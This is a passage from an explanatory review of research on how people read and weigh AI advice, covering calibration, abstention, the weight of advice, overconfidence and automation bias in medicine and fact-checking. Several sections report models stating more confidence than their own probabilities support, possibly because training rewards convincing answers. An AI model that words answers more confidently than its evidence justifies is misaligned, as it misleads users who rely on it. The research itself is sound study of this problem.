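where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $m$. If half the answers get 90% and are right 70% of the time, and the other half get 60% and are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.10. The difference between the readers' error and the model's is the calibration gap. The researchers also used AUC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

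| Model | Measure | Model's own probability | Readers, ordinary answers | Readers, wording matched to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment but on 85% of a larger sample. Someone who applied the 85% figure to every answer would have looked badly overconfident. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose readers had the largest error, because that model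 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). The AUC, which doesn't depend on readers' general level of trust, was only about 0.6, so readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the models' explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. People believed the more confident wordings more. They also believed long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (typically 34), and short ones more than a bare answer. But the long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the bare answers).

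The last column of the table comes from this second experiment. The researchers assigned the wordings without regard to the model's probability, then kept only the ratings where the two matched. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results, which overstates the method's benefit. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error averaged 0.20 and the AUC 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still clearly better than with ordinary answers.

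Reading the AI's confidence more accurately didn't lead people to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's probability. They knew too little about the subjects to do better. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if people can act on it, such as by asking an expert or looking it up.

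Even people who can look things up don't always do so when they should. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them, and let them consult any other source. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and not on the answer they were given. Some always checked and others never did. Friendliness, like length, was no evidence that an answer was correct, but the half of participants who had a warm, friendly chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who had a neutral one.

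### The model's share and the reader's

Figures from Steyvers and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much misreading comes from the models' wording. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.75 for the model's own probabilities and 0.59 for readers, a gap of 0.16. Matching the wording to the probability closed about two thirds of the gap, compared with half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM2. That share came from the models' wording, since readers did better once it reflected the probability. Readers aren't to blame for all of the rest, because three phrases can't convey every difference between 20% and 100%. They are wrong to be swayed by an answer's length, though the mistake is understandable if people who write at length usually know more.

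GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 are long obsolete. Three 2026 papers examine the confidence that newer models state when asked, but not how people interpret it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models did better than the human tester, but several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports suitably low confidence.

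The third paper, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), asked six models to identify a teenager's answer and state their confidence. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right, and were sometimes less likely. Average confidence differed greatly between the models, so a stated confidence of 90% was a better clue to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was correct. This was a single unusual task, but the result resembles that of the earlier trivia experiment, where picking an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked no better than chance.

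Verbal confidence has the same problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the accuracy of two Llama models was about the same whatever wording they used. Even a skilled reader could not have used the Llama models' wording to judge their accuracy, so an ideal user would ignore it.

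Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why models word their answers more confidently than their own probabilities justify. First, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may reward answers that are too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may continue with the text that best fits that answer, which will be an argument for it.

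### When the AI gives no answer

Some AI systems abstain on certain cases, meaning they withhold their advice, usually because it is likely to be wrong or unhelpful. The meaning of a missing answer depends on the rule that determines when the system abstains.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI reports disease in 30 of them and in 10 healthy patients, and it clears 5 sick and 840 healthy ones. It gives no answer for the remaining 15 sick and 100 healthy patients. Of these 115, 13% are sick, compared with 5% of all patients. A doctor who treats the lack of an answer as an all-clear has misread it, because sick patients were almost three times as likely as healthy ones to get no answer. If the AI had skipped patients at random, a missing answer would not have been evidence either way. The doctor can't tell which case applies unless someone explains when the AI gives no answer,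 so this misreading is often the designer's fault.

Clinicians who get no prediction from an AI do not always decide as they would have without the AI, though developers commonly assume they do. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong AI advice, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. They missed these cases because of how they responded to the missing predictions, not because of the accuracy of the rule for withholding them. Only clinicians who were new to AI were affected. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that there was nothing to find, or they may have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction, since it withheld only some of its predictions for each patient.

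An AI's silence can also change how people treat the advice they get later. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before and after hearing from an AI. One group got advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise when its input would be beneficial, and on two decisions it showed "No advice available." The researchers picked those two at random, so the silence carried no information. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice of the same quality.

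The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes been silent accepted its later advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% in the other group. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% with the sometimes silent AI and 73% with the other, a difference that could be chance. Relative to the rest, the self-rated experts also got more answers right when the AI was sometimes silent.

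The AI's silences seem to have led experts to give its advice more weight, but they didn't noticeably raise experts' confidence in it. The data therefore don't support the idea that experts took the silences as a sign that the AI spoke only when it had something good to offer. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of comparing advice with their own judgement, and that silence gives them a rest. Experts with the sometimes silent AI did report about 20% less mental burden, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

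### Guessing what else the AI can do

People also have to judge how good an AI is at the task in hand, often after seeing it do only a few other things. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalization function. It takes an AI's answer to one question and gives a person's belief about whether the AI will get another right.

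In a survey, researchers asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. That model predicts that people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

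What people infer about an AI's abilities affects which questions they give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better by any fixed test. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she uses it equally for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user of the simpler model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

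Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes matter a lot, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They compared people's predicted beliefs about eight models with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest when a user needed to be only 50% sure of an answer before relying on it, and lowest when the user needed to be 99% sure. At 99%, however, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a small early model, scored 0.392. So people were slightly more inclined to trust GPT-4 where it was wrong, but the score doesn't rise when a model is wrong less often, and a user could still get fewer errors with GPT-4.

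In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people generalize as they do because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. With humans, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose strong students fail 1% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while weak students fail 20% and 80%. A weak student is then 20 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. Now suppose that a good AI fails 10% of problems and a poor one 30%, however hard the problems are for people. The poor AI is three times as likely to fail on any problem. Someone who judges the AI like a student will therefore make far too much of an easy mistake and slightly too little of a hard one.

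Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones, but the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's success. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

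A further experiment showed that a human-like design encourages people to make this mistaken inference, which can lead them to use AI for the wrong problems. Participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human and giving it to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best strategy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems, which would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% for using it on everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything and 55% used the best strategy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% used the best strategy.

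People can also give up on a good AI because its errors look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some answers missed the point in a way a person might, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were much further off, such as recommending a brand of baby food instead. Parents rated both kinds as equally useless. Yet 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

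Some related experiments suggest that people use what they know about humans to predict how an AI will behave. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people expect an AI to choose as they would about as much as they expect other people to, but they predict other people's choices more accurately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

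In a newer experiment, an AI's failures on easy tasks didn't put people off much more than its failures on hard ones, contrary to expectation. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

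The result suggests that a pattern of errors unlike a human's matters less when people can see it clearly. In this study, all the failures were at one end of the range of difficulty, and participants saw the diagrams in order. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at almost everything else, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. The result doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux, since a small effect may have gone undetected and people's general expectations of AI did fall more after failures on simple diagrams.

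## Giving the AI too little weight

Someone who has read an AI's output correctly still has to decide how far to move towards it. Psychologists studied this question with human advisers long before AI, using an experiment called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is how far she moves, as a share of the distance between the two estimates:

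$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

If a judge first estimates 400 km, the adviser says 600 km and the judge settles on 460 km, she has given the advice a weight of 60/200, or 30%. A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0%, and one who adopts it completely gives it 100%.

Studies usually find that people discount advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found an average weight of 39%, meaning that people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be lower, because their checks suggested that some studies with low weights were never published. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, but the way researchers described the adviser did.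 People moved 32% of the way towards advisers who sounded poor, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones.

Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's.

### How much advice deserves

Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with a weight of 50%, which is right when the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent. More generally, if neither party tends to err in one direction and the variances of their errors are $\sigma_J^2$ for the judge and $\sigma_A^2$ for the adviser, the ideal weight is

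$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2}.$$

An adviser whose typical error is half the judge's should get 80% of the weight, so even the 48% that people give to good advisers may be far too low. The ideal weight can also be below 50%. In the hospital-stay example it was 33%, because the person had already taken the average stay into account, which made their own estimate more precise than the AI's output.

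Giving advice little weight doesn't prove reluctance to use it. In one experiment, pairs of people who made a joint estimate gave advice only about two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it. In *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, Schultze et al. (2019) reanalysed the data and concluded that the pairs were no more reluctant than the individuals. Two people's joint estimate is usually better than one person's, so pairs have less to gain from advice.

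The cost of discounting depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the judge's own estimates have an average squared error of 100:

| Judge's behaviour | Squared error with an equally good adviser | Squared error with an adviser whose errors are half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 100 | 100 |
| Moves 39% of the way | 52 | 41 |
| Gives it the ideal weight | 50 | 20 |

Discounting advice does fairly little harm when the adviser is another participant who is as accurate as the judge. A judge who moves 39% of the way toward the advice still gets 95% of its value. When the adviser is a much more accurate AI, the same shift gets her only 74% of the value, and her error is twice what it could be.

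These figures assume that everyone moves the same distance toward the advice. If 39% of people adopted the advice of an equally good adviser and the rest ignored it, the average weight would also be 39%, but the average squared error would stay at 100. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

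### Aversion and appreciation

Two early findings about advice from algorithms seem to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts more accurately than a person. They later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

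Both findings can be true, since people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger until they see the algorithm fail. Neither shows whether people give an algorithm the right weight, because someone can trust an AI more than she trusts other people and still rely too much on her own judgment.

Newer reviews suggest that whether people favour AI depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations over two decades of consumer research, but almost none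 in the most recent years. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies. The two reviews' findings differ on robots, which drew the most negative responses in one and the stronger appreciation in the other.

Experiments with current chatbots show why people's stated preferences are a poor guide to how much weight they give advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant or with nobody. People rated the chatbot almost one standard deviation more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers. But average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.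 When the advisers named a sum, the chatbot and the humans suggested almost the same amount on average (about £36), so people had little reason to donate differently.

Some recent experiments do find that people hold AI to a different standard. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures and said they came from an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it was a human's.

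People also seem to resist some conclusions more than others. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants departed further from the AI's verdict the more confident the AI was. This is partly because a rating near the end of a scale leaves more room to differ. But participants departed about 1.75 times as far from very confident accusations as from very confident verdicts of honesty. This was true whether the AI's accuracy was high or low.

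People also give AI too much weight. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly corrected this.

People can also neglect an AI's advice without distrusting it. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) asked 1,408 people to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag could hold, and an AI proposed a solution to each puzzle. Anyone could add up the values and submit the better of their own solution and the AI's, yet people sometimes submitted one worse than the AI's. Paying more for good answers made no difference. Since the totals showed which solution was better, people must either have failed to compare them or have preferred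 their own.

### Distrust of the AI and overconfidence in oneself

How people use an AI depends on how much they trust both the AI and themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request a chatbot's advice. People requested advice more when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves.

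The weight of advice can't separate these two causes, because a judge who moves too little may undervalue the advice or overvalue her own estimate. It also works badly for probabilities. Suppose a person and an AI have independent evidence about a claim that is true half the time. Her evidence supports 70% and the AI's supports 80%. She should multiply the odds and arrive at 90%, which is higher than either estimate. Her weight of advice would then be 200%, although she has done nothing wrong.

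Economists often use a model that Grether proposed in 1980. Let $x$ be the AI's probability, $s$ the probability that the person's own evidence supports, and $p$ her final belief. In its simplest form, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + c\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If the claim is true half the time and the two sources are independent, an ideal user has $b=c=1$. With any other base rate, she also has to subtract the base rate's log odds once, because both probabilities already include it. A user's $b$ is below 1 if she distrusts the AI, and her $c$ is above 1 if she is overconfident in her own evidence.

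Both errors can lead to exactly the same decisions. If people answer "true" whenever $p$ is above 50%, their answer depends only on whether the right-hand side is positive, and doubling both $b$ and $c$ doesn't change that. Someone with $b=0.5$ and $c=1$ therefore gives the same answers as someone with $b=1$ and $c=2$:

| User | Final belief when the AI says 80% and her own evidence supports 26% | Final belief when the AI says 50% and her own evidence supports 80% |
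|---|---|---|
| Ideal ($b=1$, $c=1$) | 59% | 80% |
| Distrustful ($b=0.5$, $c=1$) | 41% | 80% |
| Overconfident ($b=1$, $c=2$) | 33% | 94% |

In the first case, both the distrustful and the overconfident user wrongly answer "false". Researchers can distinguish them in the second case, because the overconfident user is too sure of herself even when the AI contributes nothing. Researchers therefore need the probabilities people assign as well as their answers. Decisions can also show the difference when the threshold isn't 50%, such as when a doctor orders follow-up at a probability of one third.

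The distinction affects the remedy, since evidence of the AI's accuracy may reassure someone who distrusts it but won't make an overconfident person doubt herself. An experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) fits this. The researchers showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. They then gave participants an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let them revise their answers. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Even after seeing its advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

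Half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). The information made almost no difference to how much they changed their judgments or to their overall opinion of the AI. At the end, they put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the other participants put it at 67%.

The results also show a limit of the Grether model. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under, so this advice should multiply the odds that a person is over 21 by about 2.8. A participant who starts at 45% should move to 69%, but those who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 percentage points. Participants who were almost certain the person was under 21 moved much further, from 2.5% to 32% on average. If their initial belief was sound, they should have moved only to about 7%.

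A fixed $b$ can't produce this pattern, because the same number of bits moves a belief furthest in percentage points when the belief starts near 50%. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules fit better. In one, people move part of the way towards a fixed belief that agrees with the AI's recommendation. In the other, people who already agree with the AI don't move, and the rest move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with it. The large moves may still be sensible, since people who say 2.5% are often less accurate than that figure implies. The AI in this experiment gave only a verdict, and people may respond differently to a stated probability.

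### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that is the most detailed attempt to separate distrust from overconfidence. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.

In its first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database of almost 42,000 that other people had written from Wikipedia articles and checked against them. Participants knew that about 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, they saw an AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, and entered their own probability with a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. After each statement, they learned whether it was true.

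The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to each word. They calibrated these probabilities against the right answers before displaying them. Participants learned what the calibrated probabilities meant and answered questions to check their understanding.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. To look beyond this average, the researchers estimated $V(x)$, the probability that a person answers correctly when the AI displays the probability $x$. Someone who always follows the AI is right with probability $x$ if $x$ is above 50% and $1-x$ if it is below.

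| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy, $V(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did much better than the AI when it was uncertain. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They could always have copied its answer, so they must have overruled it too often on these statements. Their overall results were similar to the AI's because the gain on the uncertain statements offset the loss on the others.

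The same curve gives a rough forecast of how accurate people would be with better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that people who saw its probabilities would be right on only 83.0%, if they responded to each probability as the participants did in 2024. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 73.3% for the AI alone and 74.1% for people with the AI. The more often an AI is confident, the more accuracy people lose by overruling it. The forecast doesn't allow for the possibility that people would come to trust a better AI more.

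To measure how much accuracy people lost by combining the evidence badly, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted the truth from the AI's probability and the participant's final one. It was right 75.3% of the time, about 2 percentage points more than the participants. By this estimate, poor use of the evidence caused at least 7.7% of the participants' mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the formula used only the probability each person reported, and an ideal user would also have the information behind that probability.

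### Measuring people's own evidence

The participants seem to have been overconfident. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. But these error rates don't separate the loss due to overconfidence from the loss due to distrust of the AI. To separate them, the researchers had to know what each person's own evidence supported before the AI influenced it.

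The data came from a second stage, in which 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. In one arrangement, people saw the AI's probability for each statement. In another, they knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true.

The method has three steps:

1. When people don't see the AI's probability, their answers depend only on their own evidence. If the statements to which they give 90% are true 75% of the time, evidence that leads someone to say 90% really supports 75%. This gives the calibrated value $s$ of each person's evidence.
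2. People who see the AI may put in less effort, so their own evidence may be weaker. The researchers estimated how $s$ varied with the time people took, whether they opened the Google link and whether they reported using an outside source. From this they worked out what range of evidence people would have had when they did see the AI.
3. They then matched the two groups by rank. Suppose that, among statements to which the AI gives 80%, a tenth of people have evidence that supports more than 75%, and a tenth report a final probability above 95%. Someone whose evidence supports 75% must then have reported 95%. An ideal user with independent evidence would have said about 87%, after subtracting the 65% base rate once.

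Repeating this for every combination gives the rule that people used, without assuming that it follows the Grether model. The researchers estimated the ideal rule from how often statements were true for each combination of $s$ and $x$. The estimate was close to what the ideal rule would be if the two sources were independent.

People gave far too much weight to their own evidence and slightly too little to the AI. Weighting both ideally would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

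These estimates rest on strong assumptions. The method treats a person's evidence as a single number. It also assumes that any effect of the AI on what people find out shows up in the three measures of effort, that stronger evidence for a statement always leads to a higher final probability, and that everyone uses the same rule. The last assumption looks doubtful, since some participants said afterwards that they went with the AI when they were stuck, and one had stopped looking at its probabilities. If people do use different rules, the estimates are averages that may not describe any one person.

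The method may also measure more than overconfidence. If people moved the slider carelessly, some of their extreme answers would be accidents that made them look too sure of themselves. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 0.1 is large, and it agrees with the direct evidence that statements people called certain were often wrong.

### Amateurs and radiologists

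According to the Grether model, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as about a quarter as strong as it was ($b=0.26$) and were not overconfident in their own ($c=0.87$). The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence nearly the right weight ($b=0.8$) but greatly exaggerated the strength of their own ($c=1.6$).

Judged by their decisions alone, the two groups would seem to make the same mistake. The ratio of $b$ to $c$ is 0.5 for the fact-checkers and 0.3 for the radiologists, where an ideal user with independent evidence would have 1. But their probabilities differ, as this example with a base rate of 50% shows:

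| AI's probability | Probability from own evidence | Ideal user | Fact-checkers' weights | Radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

When the AI disagrees with them, both the fact-checkers and the radiologists stay too close to their own view. When it agrees, the fact-checkers become too sure, while the radiologists are not sure enough.

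The ratios $b/c$ also help explain why overconfidence mattered so much more in the fact-checking experiment. Lowering the fact-checkers' $c$ to 1 would raise their ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, while raising their $b$ to 1 would bring it only to 0.63. For the radiologists, nearly all of the improvement would have to come from raising $b$.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities and are more open to advice. This is plausible because radiologists spend years reading images and the fact-checkers had known their task for less than an hour. But nobody has tested it by giving amateurs and professionals the same task. The two experiments also differed in the AI, the subject and the method of estimation. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same images, so some of the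 AI's evidence was not new to them and an ideal user would not have given it full weight.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI called it certainly true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. Some of this difference may be because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

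Comparing people who saw the AI's probability with people who didn't gives a fairer estimate of its effect. Seeing it reduced the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45, and the use of outside sources from 69% of statements to 63%. The drop in time was 7 seconds when the probability was above 75%, 4 seconds when it was below 25%, and 1 second in between.

The lost effort did little damage overall. The researchers estimate that because of it, people's own evidence, used alone, would have given the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often. The damage was concentrated in statements the AI rated as probably false, where the drop was 2.7 points. These statements were rare, and the researchers suggest that a low probability therefore changed people's beliefs more.

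Checking less is reasonable when the AI is almost certain, because a quick search will seldom change the right answer. An ideal user who valued her time would also check less, but she would then give her own hasty impression less weight. The fact-checkers did not make this adjustment well. Their probabilities were furthest from the truth when they had consulted no outside source.

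## Giving the AI too much weight

In the hospital-stay example, someone who trusted the AI far too much did worse than she would have done alone, while someone who ignored it lost only its help. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence and thinking it over. This bias leads to commission errors, where people act on a wrong recommendation, such as by treating a disease the AI wrongly reported, and omission errors, where people miss something because the AI didn't flag it.

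Omission errors are easy to overlook because a missing flag doesn't look like advice. It is still evidence, though often weak. The AI in the rare-disease example gives no flag for 30% of sick patients and 99% of healthy ones, so a missing flag multiplies the odds of disease by about 0.3. Suppose a radiologist's own separate reading gives a patient a 70% chance of disease. If the AI gives no flag, she should lower her estimate to 41%, which still justifies follow-up if her threshold is one third. If she counts the missing flag twice, she ends at 18% and sends home a patient who should have had follow-up.

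The idea comes from aviation, where autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, recounts Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. It also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review traced such errors to attention, since people most often skip checking the automation when they have a lot else to do.

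### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually study automation bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

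| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions clearly had a strong influence, even on very experienced radiologists, but it is less clear that the radiologists gave them too much weight. The last column weights the other two by the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the less experienced groups would have done better by following the supposed AI even more often. We can't tell whether they would have done better still without it, because comparing results for right and wrong suggestions doesn't measure their unaided accuracy.

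They also had good reason to trust it. Someone who starts out thinking every level of accuracy is equally likely, and then sees ten correct answers in a row, should expect the next to be correct with probability 11/12, or 92%. The researchers led them to a reasonable belief and then made it false.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

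Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

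These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect those who hadn't consulted it, the loss on those cases among those who did was around 40 points. The errors evidently still affected physicians who had taken the course. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have with none.

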